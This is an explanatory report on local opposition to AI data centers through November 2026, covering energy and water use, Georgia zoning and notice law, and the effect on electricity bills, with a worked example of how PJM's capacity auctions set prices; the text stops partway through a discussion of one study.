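# Local opposition to AI data centers in the United States and worldwide, as of November 2026

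## AI data centers and the reports of November 2026

A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Companies have run such buildings for decades to store photographs and email, stream video and process payments. The ones they now build to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) are much larger. Since about 2021, people living near proposed sites have tried to stop, delay or set terms for the projects. This opposition was at first mainly in Europe and Latin America, and by 2026 it was also present in most US states.

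Construction has sped up over the same years. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 report by the International Energy Agency, puts the largest technology companies' capital spending at more than $400 billion in 2025 and projects that it will rise by another 75 percent in 2026. The United States has at least 4,000 data centers, and about 3,000 more are planned or under construction, according to Axios' *The data center fight is heating up. Here's how they work*.

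### Servers, chips and heat

A data center often looks like a big windowless warehouse from the road. Inside, the servers stand in metal racks about the size of a large refrigerator, alongside storage drives and the networking equipment that connects everything.

An ordinary server relies on a general-purpose processor, which handles a mix of small jobs and is idle for part of the day. AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once. A GPU built for AI draws several times as much electricity as an ordinary processor, and training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working on a single job. These GPUs constantly exchange results, so engineers pack them close together to keep the links short.

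Packing chips more densely has changed data center buildings. The IEA found that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and it expects a further fourfold rise by 2027, when a single rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Because thousands of chips start and pause together, a site's demand can also swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and operators are adding batteries to smooth it.

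More efficient software and hardware have cut the energy needed for a given AI task by a factor of ten or more each year, and a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same length of time. But generating a video or running an AI agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times more electricity than a simple text answer, and many more people are using the systems. As a result, electricity use still rose in 2025, by 17 percent across all data centers and by 50 percent in those focused on AI.

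Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. An AI rack gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, more than moving air can easily carry away, so operators increasingly pipe liquid to the chips and release the heat outdoors through fans, chillers or cooling towers. Towers that evaporate water use less electricity than chillers but consume more water.

A site also needs a lot of land. Hyperscale data centers, very large facilities that now commonly draw hundreds of megawatts, often cover more than a million square feet, according to Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to restrict them. Project Sail, proposed for Coweta County, Georgia, southwest of Atlanta, would span more than 4.9 million square feet (about 112 acres), as Shah reported in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S* (2026). By comparison, the draft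 rules in the City of Tucson's *Data Centers FAQ* (2026) would treat anything above 50,000 square feet as large-scale.

The grid connection is often harder to get than the land. A large site needs high-voltage lines and usually its own substation, and the wait can last years. Some US developers have responded by planning gas-fired power plants on site. The IEA calculates that such a plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the demand it serves to be reliable, and it doubts that this route is necessarily faster, because turbines are in short supply. Satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of these projects.

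Even a site with a good grid connection keeps backup generators, usually diesel. Operators have to run them from time to time to test them. A typical unit supplies two or three megawatts, so a 200-megawatt site may need 70 to 100 of them. Data Center Dynamics' *Phoenix, Arizona to clamp down on data centers* reports that Phoenix mayor Kate Gallego cited the generators' noise when the city moved to tighten its rules.

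### The size of the new sites

Power is the rate at which a building uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts. The IEA's overview page *Artificial intelligence* equates 100 MW with the consumption of 100,000 households, or roughly 1,000 households per megawatt.

Scottsdale, Arizona, a city next to Phoenix, shows how much larger new data centers are than older ones. Two have operated near its airport since about 2000, and city staff, who compare them to big offices or warehouses, report no trouble from either. *Scottsdale Council Moves to Regulate Data Centers* (Focal News, 2026) quotes Kevin Burke, the city's senior director of economic development, who puts sites of that kind at 5 to 15 MW and the smallest new hyperscale sites at 200 MW. By those figures, even the smallest hyperscale site has about 13 to 40 times the capacity of an older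 one, enough for a city of 200,000 homes rather than a small town.

No official threshold defines a hyperscale data center. The IEA gives 10 to 25 MW for a traditional data center and says a hyperscale AI site can exceed 100 MW, which is half of Burke's minimum. The largest data center under construction could use as much electricity as two million households, or about 2 GW by the same rule of thumb.

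Data centers still use a small share of the world's electricity. The IEA puts it at 1.5 percent in 2025 and expects about 3 percent by 2030, but its own totals give 1.7 percent for 2025. Its April report has data centers using 485 terawatt-hours that year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), and its *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) puts world consumption at 28,600. Axios gives 1.5 percent as the share for 2024, which matches the IEA totals after subtracting a year's growth from each, so 1.7 percent is probably the better figure for 2025. Both IEA accounts project that data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030.

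Data centers cluster, so the global average is a poor guide to any one place. They used 23 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2025, up from 5 percent a decade earlier (Rogers, 2026, *The data center fight is going global*). In the United States the share was about 4 percent in 2024, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimates that it could reach 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030. Such a wide range makes it hard to decide today how many power plants to build.

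### The parties to a project

A project usually begins with a developer, the company that picks a site, assembles the land, applies for permits and puts up the building. In Coweta County the developer is Atlas Development. The tenant is the company whose servers will fill the building, often a cloud or AI firm such as Microsoft or Amazon. It decides how much computing it wants, which determines how much power and what kind of cooling the building must provide. Large technology companies also develop many sites for themselves, acting as both developer and tenant. Sometimes a developer seeks approval before it has signed a tenant, so nobody at the public hearing can say who will move in.

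The landowner decides whether to sell and at what price. Farmland is worth far more once a data center can be built on it, so the sale contract often depends on the local government's approval, which gives the owner a stake in the vote.

The utility runs the wires and, in many states, the power plants too. It studies how a new data center would affect its network, then decides what equipment the connection requires and when it can deliver power. US utilities generally have a duty to serve customers in their territory, so they more often offer a connection date several years away than refuse. Data centers often request a larger connection than they need at first and add servers gradually, as the IEA points out, so the utility may build for demand that arrives late or never.

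The local council, or the county board in rural areas, controls land use. It votes on rezoning, which changes the uses allowed on a property. It can require a conditional-use permit, which is granted case by case with conditions, for example on noise. It may also declare a moratorium, a temporary halt to applications, approvals or construction. In Coweta County, the board approved Project Sail by three votes to two. The county administrator told Shah that the members in favor cited its long-term financial benefits to the county. Opponents have since gone to court.

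A state regulator, not the council, approves the electricity prices that most private utilities charge their ratepayers, the customers on regulated prices. Many states call this regulator a public service commission or public utilities commission, and in many states it also reviews plans for new power plants. It can approve a large-load tariff, a set of special prices and contract terms meant to keep other customers from paying the cost of serving very large users. It generally has no authority over where a data center is built.

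This division frustrates residents. Someone who objects to both the noise and the electricity bill has to argue before two different bodies, and a town that refuses a data center can still have to help pay for the power plant that serves one in the next county. Governors and legislatures can change the powers of both bodies, so the argument has moved to state capitals.

### November 2026 and the years before it

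Three news reports from the second half of November 2026 show how far the conflict had spread.

On 21 November, residents met in South Fulton, a city southwest of Atlanta, to demand more say in data center decisions, WSB-TV reported in *‘It’s just out of control’* (2026). They complained that officials rezone land before many neighbors know about a project, and that the legally required signs and newspaper notices are not enough.

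The Scottsdale city council has instructed its attorney to explore rules for large-scale data centers (Ryman, *Scottsdale eyes data center rules even as big projects stay away*, ABC15 Phoenix, 26 November 2026). City officials think such a project is unlikely because Scottsdale lacks the sites.

On 16 November the US public broadcaster NPR aired Sherlock's *It's not just the U.S., the movement against data centers is global* (2026), about activists who learn tactics from allies in other countries. By 22 November, local stations had published it on their websites as an article titled *How the movement against data centers has gone global*.

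Metro Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, long the industry's largest market, in data center construction in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property firm CBRE summarized by Vincent in *CBRE* (2026). Scottsdale, by contrast, has two small, quiet buildings and no large project in view. Its council was responding to events elsewhere, which suggests that a city no longer needs a proposal of its own to start writing rules.

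The cooperation that Sherlock described was visible ten days before the broadcast. On 6 November, more than 100 protesters entered a Microsoft construction site outside Amsterdam, the first in a weekend of actions across 16 European countries, according to Democracy Now!'s *Un grupo de manifestantes llevan a cabo medidas de protesta* (2026). *Rebelión ciudadana en varios países de Europa* (2026), from the Spanish outlet El Salto, reported 15 countries and more than 100 organizations.

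Complaints about single buildings go back further. In 2018 the operator CyrusOne had to install noise-reducing equipment in Chandler, another city near Phoenix, after neighbors compared the hum to mosquitoes. Disputes over whether large sites should be built at all date from around 2021:

- 2021: Ireland's grid operator stops issuing connections around Dublin for fear of blackouts, a halt that Rogers notes lasted until December 2025.
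- 2022: Meta drops a hyperscale project at Zeewolde in the Netherlands after a local campaign.
- 2022: Campaigners in Uruguay go to court to learn what Google is planning and find a cooling system that would use two million gallons of drinking water a day.
- Late 2022: Chandler becomes the first city in the Phoenix area to restrict data centers by ordinance, and Phoenix follows in 2025.
- October 2024: A London researcher tells Euronews (2024) that "data centre activism" is starting to take shape as a movement, mostly in Europe and Latin America.
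- Early 2025: A Coweta County resident starts the Facebook group "Stop Project Sail", which grows to more than 8,000 members.
- June 2026: A statewide moratorium passes in New York, which Engelfried (2026), in *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*, takes as a measure of the movement's speed.
- 14 July 2026: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs an executive order to halt new hyperscale data centers, the first such moratorium by any state.
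- 18 July 2026: Opponents hold 142 protests in 42 states on a single day, by the count in Shah.
- 1 September 2026: Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, calls for a statewide pause, citing water supply and energy costs, as Williams reported in *Arizona AG calls for statewide pause on new data centers* (2026).
- 3 November 2026: Data centers figure in votes across the United States, and Georgia elects as governor Keisha Lance Bottoms, who has promised a one-year moratorium.

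## How a project is approved and when residents find out

In Georgia, a data center on land without the right zoning needs a vote of the city council or county commission. The developer has usually worked on the site for months before officials announce the vote, and state law lets them announce it as little as 15 days ahead. Most complaints from metro Atlanta residents stem from the delay between the developer starting work and officials announcing the vote.

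### From the site search to the vote

A developer first looks for land close to high-voltage lines and fiber-optic cables. It then usually pays the landowner for an option, which is the right to buy the land at an agreed price within a set period. If the rezoning fails, the developer can let the option lapse. Nothing on the land changes in the meantime, so neighbors see no sign of the project there.

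The developer then talks with the utility about power and with local officials about zoning, roads and taxes. The officials often sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which bars them from revealing the project's details or the company behind it. Their documents then use a code name, such as Project Sail in Coweta County.

When the plans are firm enough, the developer files an application with the city or county. The project may need a rezoning, a special-use permit (also called a conditional-use permit) or both. In Statesboro, in southeast Georgia, the developers of one site asked the city to rezone 27 acres for offices and also needed a special permit.

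A large project also goes through a regional review, which Georgia calls the Development of Regional Impact process. The city or county reports the project to a regional planning commission, which studies what roads, water and other infrastructure the project would need. In metro Atlanta the parties meet within 10 days of that report unless one of them asks for a different date, according to the Georgia Department of Community Affairs' *Developments of Regional Impact*.

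For residents, the review is mainly a way to learn about projects. It is often how a large development first becomes public, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported. For several months of 2025, the department stopped accepting data centers for review because they were not among the 20 types of development its rules covered. Councils could still approve projects while the department rewrote the rules, but the public had no central place to see what developers were proposing across the state, the newspaper noted. The department's board adopted new rules that November.

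The review cannot stop a project because its findings are only advisory (Georgia Planning Association, *Different Perspectives in Developing Policy*, 2025). At the November meeting, an official stressed that approval is "entirely a local decision" (The Current, 2025). Smaller projects are not reviewed at all. Some commenters on the rules wanted a threshold of 300,000 square feet for all data centers, which suggests that the threshold is higher in parts of the state.

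Then officials schedule a hearing and announce it. Georgia's Zoning Procedures Law requires the city or county to publish the hearing's time, place and purpose in a local newspaper 15 to 45 days beforehand, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If a landowner or developer asked for the rezoning, the notice must also give the property's location and its current and proposed zoning, and a sign must stand in a conspicuous place on the property. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 155* (2025), in force for zoning decisions since 1 July 2025, requires the sign to go up 15 to 45 days before the hearing. Previously, the law set only the 15-day minimum for the sign.

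Georgia law does not require a letter to anyone who lives nearby. Its requirements are minimums, and cities and counties may add others, as *House Bill 1405* (2022) also stated when it was introduced in the Georgia General Assembly. The bill gives supporters and opponents at least ten minutes per side at the hearing, so 40 opponents sharing the minimum equally would have 15 seconds each.

In many places an advisory planning commission reviews the application first and makes a recommendation. Kirk and Ajanaku write in *Georgia Supreme Court Hoechstetter v. Pickens County Decision Poses Zoning Process Challenges* that practitioners have disagreed about whether a hearing before such a body is enough under state law. A cautious council therefore advertises a hearing of its own. State law sets no minimum gap between that hearing and the vote on an ordinary rezoning, so the council can do both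 in one evening.

Opponents have 30 days from the written decision to challenge it in the county's superior court, according to the judicial review section reproduced by Counsel Stack. The court presumes the decision is valid. To overturn a rezoning on its merits, challengers must show by clear and convincing evidence that it does them significant harm and has little to do with public health, safety or welfare.

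Even a weak challenge by an opponent can delay a project, because it normally freezes the next steps. Statesboro's council rezoned the 27 acres on 18 August 2026. Residents sued about a month later, as the deadline approached, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Eleven citizens and nonprofit group file legal challenge to Statesboro data center* (2026). The city attorney concluded that the suit had frozen action on the special permit, the paper reported in *Action on data center special permit frozen by lawsuit, says city attorney* (2026).

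Residents who miss the deadline to appeal a zoning decision usually cannot challenge it later. In *Cobb County v. Ray Murphy* (2026), the Court of Appeals of Georgia ruled that a trial court should have dismissed claims against a 2022 zoning decision because Murphy had not appealed it. A later council cannot simply reverse an approval either. Tyrone, a town south of Atlanta, rezoned land for a Microsoft data center in March 2024 and had received the application for site plan review by 1 November 2026. The Town of Tyrone's *Microsoft Data Center Project Information* page explains that the town cannot revoke the approval because the rights it granted have vested. Residents who first noticed the project when the site plan arrived were too late to contest the zoning.

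### A worked timetable

The dates below are invented, but they follow the state minimums. The example is a large project that needs one rezoning, in a county that adds no notice rules of its own.

| Date | What happens | What a neighbor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | The developer signs an option on a farm and starts talks with the county under an NDA | Nothing |
| 1 September | The developer applies for a rezoning, and the county reports the project for regional review | The application and the regional filing, for anyone who thinks to look |
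| 2 November | The newspaper prints the notice, and a sign goes up on the farm | The date of the hearing |
| 17 November | Commissioners hold the hearing and vote the same evening | The result |
| 18 November | The county issues its written decision | The 30 days for going to court have begun |
| 18 December | The 30 days run out | A challenge will now normally fail |

By the hearing, the developer in this example has had ten months to prepare, while a neighbor who sees the sign the day it goes up has had 15 days. Someone who hears about the vote on 21 November has 27 days left to find a lawyer and the money to pay one.

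Residents who miss the hearing are worse off when a project needs a special-use permit than when it needs a rezoning. In a rezoning case the court can hear new evidence, but for a special-use permit it reviews only the record of the local proceedings, which contains nothing from them. The legal nature of a rezoning was in dispute for more than ten years, and Galloway, Jones and Williams (2025), in *Zoning and Land Use Law*, ask whether House Bill 155 has settled it.

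Many real projects move more slowly than this. Marietta, northwest of Atlanta, expected its council to take up a data center on 8 July 2026, a week after the planning commission's vote, but the council did not approve it until August.

### Projects that need no hearing

If the zoning code already allows data centers on a site, the developer can build one by right, without a council vote or a public hearing. Planning staff check the drawings against the code's requirements, such as height, drainage and distance from the property line, and must approve them if they comply. Neighbors can write to the staff, but the staff cannot refuse a project for reasons that are not in the code.

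Georgia also sets local authorities a deadline for deciding on land-disturbance permits, which builders need before they can clear and grade a site. If an authority misses the deadline, it has to refund the fee, and the applicant can ask a court to order a decision, according to The National Law Review. The permit does not take effect automatically when the deadline passes.

Zoning can allow data centers on a site long before a developer proposes one. The rules for an old industrial zone may permit warehouses or data processing in terms broad enough to include data centers. A county can also create an overlay district, which adds rules on top of the existing zoning and may allow new uses. If the county does this on its own initiative, it must hold a hearing and publish a newspaper notice, but it doesn't have to post signs, which are required only when someone else requests the rezoning.

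Residents of Paulding County, west of Marietta, packed a commission meeting on 23 June 2026 and said they had no idea that the county had Technology Park Overlay Districts, according to WSB-TV's *Paulding County residents pack commission meeting to push back on data center* (2026). Shannon Utz, a neighbor, said that owners of bordering land typically get a certified letter about a rezoning, but with the overlay "none of the residents knew." State law does not require such letters, so the practice Utz described presumably comes from local rules.

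Commissioner Sandy Kaecher replied that the county had started work on data centers about a year and a half earlier. Residents answered that the information was buried in public meetings and documents. Both accounts can be true, because a county can discuss zoning rules in public for 18 months and reach almost nobody. People have little reason to attend meetings until the rules apply to land they know.

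In places without zoning, there may be no hearing. In June 2026, dozens of people came to a county meeting in Angelina County, East Texas, to ask about a proposed data center. County Judge Keith Wright, who heads the county government, shared their concerns but told them the county had no authority to stop the project or declare a moratorium. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that another data center nearby had already cleared major hurdles without any county input.

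### Non-disclosure agreements and code names

Developers and economic development offices have practical reasons to keep projects secret early on. Landowners who learn that a large technology company is buying can raise their prices, and a single holdout can block a site that spans several farms. Competitors could use a site's location and power request to work out where a company plans to expand. Companies also compare many sites and build on few of them, so announcing every inquiry would start public fights over projects that are never built. An office that refuses to sign a nondisclosure agreement may lose the project to another county.

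These reasons weaken as a project advances. Once the developer holds options on all the land, the price is fixed, and by the time it applies for rezoning, it has largely settled on the site. A competitor may still find the tenant's name useful, but neighbors can judge much of a project without it if the application gives the expected noise, water use and power demand.

Secrecy can also create opponents. In Hermantown, a suburb of Duluth, Minnesota, residents learned from internal emails that state, county, city and utility officials had known about a proposed data center campus for a year. The city released the emails after an environmental group filed a public records request, Fortune (2026) reported. "The secrecy just drives people crazy," said Jonathan Thornton, a realtor who lives across the road from the site. By January 2026 the project was on hold because of challenges to the city's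 environmental review.

In Lowndes County, Alabama, the dispute is still about who is behind an 800-acre proposal called Project Red Clay. Within a few days, more than 350 residents signed a petition asking for the companies' names and projected water and energy use to be made public, according to NRDC's *Lowndes County, Alabama Residents Call for Accountability and Transparency*. NRDC, an environmental group, sides with the petitioners.

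It is hard to tell how common these agreements are, because an NDA can itself be secret. During Georgia's pause in regional reviews, one critic complained to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that "all the NDAs being signed by local officials" made projects hard to track, but this was an impression rather than a count.

### The South Fulton meeting and the law

Residents who met in South Fulton on 21 November 2026 wanted more transparency from their elected officials and better notice than signs and newspapers provide. One of them told WSB-TV that people had not known what was coming "until it was too late."

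Focal News' *South Fulton Residents Demand Voice in Data Center Deals* (2026) gives a fuller account, but it is unsigned and follows WSB-TV's so closely that its additional quotations warrant some caution. In it, Wanda Mosley, a community advocate, asks what the state could do to relieve residents of an "onslaught of data centers." People welcomed the one-year pause the governor-elect had promised but thought a year was too short. They discussed a multi-district data center task force that would coordinate oversight and give residents a formal way to comment on projects across county lines.

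One man at the meeting was already in a lawsuit with a developer. He declined to discuss the case but said he could spend only so much of his own money on legal fees.

At an earlier meeting, South Fulton residents had discussed 20 data centers planned for the area, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *South Fulton residents debate impact of data centers on their community*. Someone could follow that debate and still not know about a rezoning nearby. A task force might help if it published every application in one place.

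Residents don't accuse officials of skipping a required notice in either account of the November meeting, and such a failure would matter a great deal in court. In the case that became the Georgia Supreme Court's *Hoechstetter v. Pickens County*, the state's Court of Appeals wrote that a failure to follow the notice requirements makes a zoning decision invalid. A resident therefore has a much better case by proving that the newspaper notice ran only 14 days before the hearing than by proving that no neighbor read it. Some Georgia residents have sued anyway. Besides the Statesboro case, citizens have asked a court to declare the zoning invalid at OpenAI's site in Effingham County, near Savannah (Lee, 2026, *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center*).

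The South Fulton residents complain mainly that the notice required by law is too little. They have a good argument, because Georgia already requires more when a local government wants to allow apartments across its single-family zones. The government must hold at least two extra hearings at least three months before the final vote, one of them between 5 and 8 p.m. The newspaper notice must measure at least nine column inches and cannot appear among the classified ads. These rules do not cover an owner's request to rezone one property, so they are not a perfect match for most data center cases. What Paulding County did with its overlay districts is similar to the apartment rezonings, but it required no such hearings.

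Cities can go beyond the state minimum, but some fear lawsuits from developers. In a dispute over a South Fulton warehouse, the developer KMT Partners alleged that the city broke zoning law by letting residents speak against the request during a public comment period, Capital B reported. Longer notice by mail or online would be less likely to bring a lawsuit than extra speaking time, if the city wrote it into its ordinance and applied it to everyone.

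### What decided the votes nearby

Earlier notice does not guarantee a different result. In Marietta, opponents had known about the project for at least six weeks and spoke at public meetings, but still lost.

The small Marietta project would put a 12-megawatt data center on the site of a self-storage facility near Interstate 75, on 10 or 11 acres. The developer's attorney, Parks Huff, argued that computing close to users reduces data delays and that the site already had power and internet cables nearby, according to 95.5 WSB's *Residents push back as proposed Marietta data center moves forward* (2026). One resident asked for a moratorium until the city knew more, and another warned that voters would remember. The planning commission backed the rezoning 4–3. Residents spoke on both sides, with supporters citing jobs, before the council approved the project 5–2 in August. Council members then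 received threats, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta city council members receive threats after approving controversial data center* (2026).

In Douglas County, west of Atlanta, commissioners instead refused a permit for a much larger project, voting 4–1 on 7 July 2026 to cheers from the audience. Before the hearing, Stewart (2026), in *Douglas County data center sparks resident pushback*, reported that the proposal covered more than 700 acres near the county line and that residents objected to noise, water use and the effect on utility rates. One supporter had argued that the county needed the money, and Commissioner Mark Alcarez warned after the vote that the county's roads were 25 years behind.

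Douglas County's own figures show eight data center buildings in operation, six under construction and eleven more in permit review, for a total of 8.9 million square feet, according to WSB-TV's *Permit denied for new data center proposed near I-20 in Douglas County* (2026).

In Bartow County, northwest of Atlanta, a billion-dollar data center won approval at the start of November 2026 despite opposition from some residents. The developer plans to clear a 560-acre site for a 350,000-square-foot building, which would cover about eight acres if it had one floor. The city of Kingston, which has just over 700 residents, wants the revenue. The developer promises at least $2 million a year in taxes and fees, twice the city's budget, according to WSB-TV's *Billion-dollar Bartow County data center plan sparks pushback from residents* (2026). That is roughly $2,800 per resident.

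Financial benefits seem to explain these decisions better than project size or the strength of the opposition, though with so few cases this is only a plausible reading. In Kingston, one project could triple the city's income, while Douglas County could refuse one and still have 25 buildings operating or on the way. Coweta County's commissioners also cited financial benefits when they approved Project Sail. Size does not separate the approvals from the refusals, since officials approved projects of both 11 and 560 acres. Marietta fits the financial explanation less well. Officials there approved a project despite considerable opposition, and its modest size and already developed site probably made approval easier.

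Fear of lawsuits may also lead officials to approve projects. Matt Garbett, who chairs a neighborhood association's land use committee in southwest Atlanta, told Capital B that cities often approve a rezoning because they do not want to pay lawyers to defend a refusal. Courts presume that a refusal is valid, just as they do an approval, but a city that expects to win still has to pay for its defense.

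Developers can also try again after a denial. A council that denies a rezoning can consider the same land again six months later, or six months after any related court case ends. Douglas County refused a permit rather than a rezoning, so that wait may not apply there. Approval is not always final either. Coweta County's voters will decide in January 2027 whether to overturn the rezoning for Project Sail, according to *Will Coweta Outlaw All Data Centers?* (White-Stevens, 2026).

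## Whether data centers raise household electricity bills

Data centers can raise electricity bills for households hundreds of miles away, while the county that approves them collects the taxes. Whether they do depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and how much the data centers pay. Across the United States, data centers probably lowered average household rates slightly between 2015 and 2024. In PJM, the grid that covers 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and the District of Columbia, they have pushed costs up since mid-2025.

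Bills have risen for other reasons too. Utility Dive (2026), citing the July update of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), reported that residential rates were 33 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019 before adjusting for inflation. After adjusting for inflation, the average price across all customers was up 3 percent. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* lists the replacement of old grid equipment, storms, wildfires, swings in natural gas prices and growing demand among the causes. A household whose bill jumps after a data center opens nearby can't tell from the bill which of these causes raised it.

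### How a regulator sets prices

Georgia Power owns both power plants and wires, and households in its territory cannot switch to another supplier. The elected Georgia Public Service Commission, rather than a market, sets the company's prices.

The commission first adds up what the utility may collect from customers in a year. This includes fuel, staff and maintenance, part of the cost of plants and lines, and a return for the investors who financed them. It then divides the total among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories, mostly according to how much electricity each class uses and how much it adds to demand at peak hours. Finally, it sets prices that should bring in each class's share.

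A new data center raises a utility's total costs, because the utility has to build or buy more supply for it. It also adds sales, so the cost of the existing grid is spread over more kilowatt-hours. If the utility's existing yearly costs are C and its sales are Q, and the data center adds costs c and sales q, the average price changes from C/Q to (C + c)/(Q + q). The average price rises only if c/q is greater than C/Q, meaning that supplying the data center costs more per kilowatt-hour than the utility's previous average.

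A hypothetical utility with annual costs of $10 billion and sales of 80 terawatt-hours has an average cost of 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that draws about 900 MW around the clock adds 7.9 terawatt-hours of sales a year. The average falls to about 12.3 cents if serving the data center costs $0.8 billion a year, and rises to about 12.9 cents if it costs $1.3 billion. The break-even point is just under $1 billion.

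The price other customers pay matters more to a household than the average, because large customers often negotiate their own rates. If the data center pays a price p per kilowatt-hour, everyone else has to cover the remaining cost, C + c − pq, over the same sales of Q. Their price rises whenever p is less than c/q, the cost per kilowatt-hour of serving the data center. Suppose the data center costs $0.8 billion to serve, or about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, but negotiates a rate of 8 cents. The other customers then pay 12.7 cents, even though the average over all customers has fallen.

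Other customers can end up paying more if a data center leaves early than if it gets a discount. Suppose $0.5 billion of the $0.8 billion is the yearly cost of plants and lines, and the rest is fuel. If the data center closes after five years, the utility stops buying the fuel but still owes decades of payments on the plants and lines. Unless it finds another buyer for the power, the remaining customers pay 13.1 cents. The same happens if the utility builds for a data center that never arrives.

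| Case | Price for other customers, cents per kWh | Change in yearly bill for a household using 1,000 kWh a month |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | 12.5 | – |
| Costs $0.8 billion, pays the average price | 12.3 | −$26 |
| Costs $1.3 billion, pays the average price | 12.9 | +$43 |
| Costs $0.8 billion, pays 8 cents | 12.7 | +$25 |
| Leaves, with $0.5 billion a year still to pay | 13.1 | +$75 |

On 19 December 2025, Georgia's utility commission approved nearly 10 gigawatts of new supply for Georgia Power, most of it for data centers the company expects. The commission's staff had warned that the expansion could add $20 or more to a typical household's monthly bill. In the agreement that settled the case, Georgia Power promised to use revenue from large customers to put at least $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on that bill from 2029, meaning the bill would be lower than it otherwise would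 have been but could still rise. The commission has frozen the company's base rates through 2028, except for storm costs, so households will not learn for some years which forecast was closer.

### The capacity auction in PJM

In much of PJM's territory, a household's electricity supplier buys power from generators at market prices. It must also pay for capacity, which is a generator's commitment to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys capacity for the region at auction. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough. Every generator it accepts receives the same price, and suppliers pass the cost on to their customers.

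A small increase in demand can therefore be expensive for everyone. For example, a region might need 100 MW and pay $50 per megawatt per day, the price of the last offer accepted, for a total of $5,000 a day. If a 5 MW data center arrives and the next offer is $300, the region pays $300 per megawatt for all 105 MW, or $31,500 a day. The data center pays $1,500 of the extra $26,500. Existing customers pay the other $25,000, although they use no more electricity than before.

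PJM's prices have behaved much like this, as PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows:

| Year from 1 June | Price per megawatt-day | Reserve PJM aimed for | Reserve it obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

If its supplier passed on the full auction price, a household responsible for 3 kilowatts of peak demand would pay about $32 for capacity in the first of these years and $356 in the last. The last three prices were set by a cap. PJM calculates that without the cap, the July 2026 auction would have cleared at $554.72 in most of the region and cost $13.3 billion more.

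High prices have so far attracted few new power plants, though that is their purpose. The latest auction secured 525 MW from new plants and upgrades and left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability target. PJM held the auction only 23 months before the power is due, instead of the usual three years or more, which leaves little time to build. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), investors also hesitate because nobody knows how many of the proposed data centers will open or how PJM will change its rules.

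Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that watches PJM's markets, has calculated data centers' share of the cost by comparing each auction's result with what customers would have paid if PJM had left data centers out of its demand forecast. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, or 38.2 percent. Over four auctions, the total is $29.4 billion, or 46.2 percent. By the same calculation, the latest auction cost about 62 percent more than it would have without data centers.

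That calculation covers data centers in the forecast as well as those already running, so households are paying partly for data centers that haven't been built. Power Magazine reported that PJM expects peak demand to grow by about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with roughly 30 GW of that from data centers. If many of the projects fail, customers will have paid high prices to prepare for demand that never came.

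Not all of the $16.4 billion ends up on bills. PJM says some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts, which protect them from the auction price. For that reason, customers in states where regulated monopolies still own the plants are partly shielded, according to *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025).

Monitoring Analytics puts the total wholesale cost of power in the first half of 2026 at $114.50 per megawatt-hour, and says it would have been $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity costs. The difference is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $11 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours and pays the full amount. This excludes anything data centers add to the price of energy itself or to transmission costs, as Utility Dive (2026) noted when it reported a similar figure for the year through July.

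PJM's wholesale costs rose by $38 per megawatt-hour from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but more than 60 percent of the increase was in energy, so data centers' effect on capacity does not account for most of it. Energy was especially expensive in January 2026, averaging $155 per megawatt-hour, more than three times its June level.

Some critics blame PJM more than the data centers. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that errors in PJM's reliability model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They reconstructed the model and sell access to the result, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Both they and the market monitor could be right, because a badly designed auction can turn a modest increase in demand into a large increase in price. In that case, removing either the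 flaw or the data centers would save much of the same money. The $29.4 billion is therefore best read as the saving from taking data centers out of the auctions without changing the rules.

### What the studies find

Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states with growing electricity demand have tended to see smaller price increases, but Wiser cautions that the effect of data centers "could go either way." Two later reviews treat the PJM grid region as an exception. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, notes that the pattern did not hold there, and Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) concludes that planned data centers have already raised prices in the region.

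A comparison between states cannot show whether data centers change electricity prices, because developers look for cheap power and low prices may attract data centers. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to get around this problem. They needed a factor that influences where data centers go but has no other connection with electricity prices, and chose the length of the interstate highways that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. They used only the part of data center growth that this plan predicts, after accounting for each state's population and economic output.

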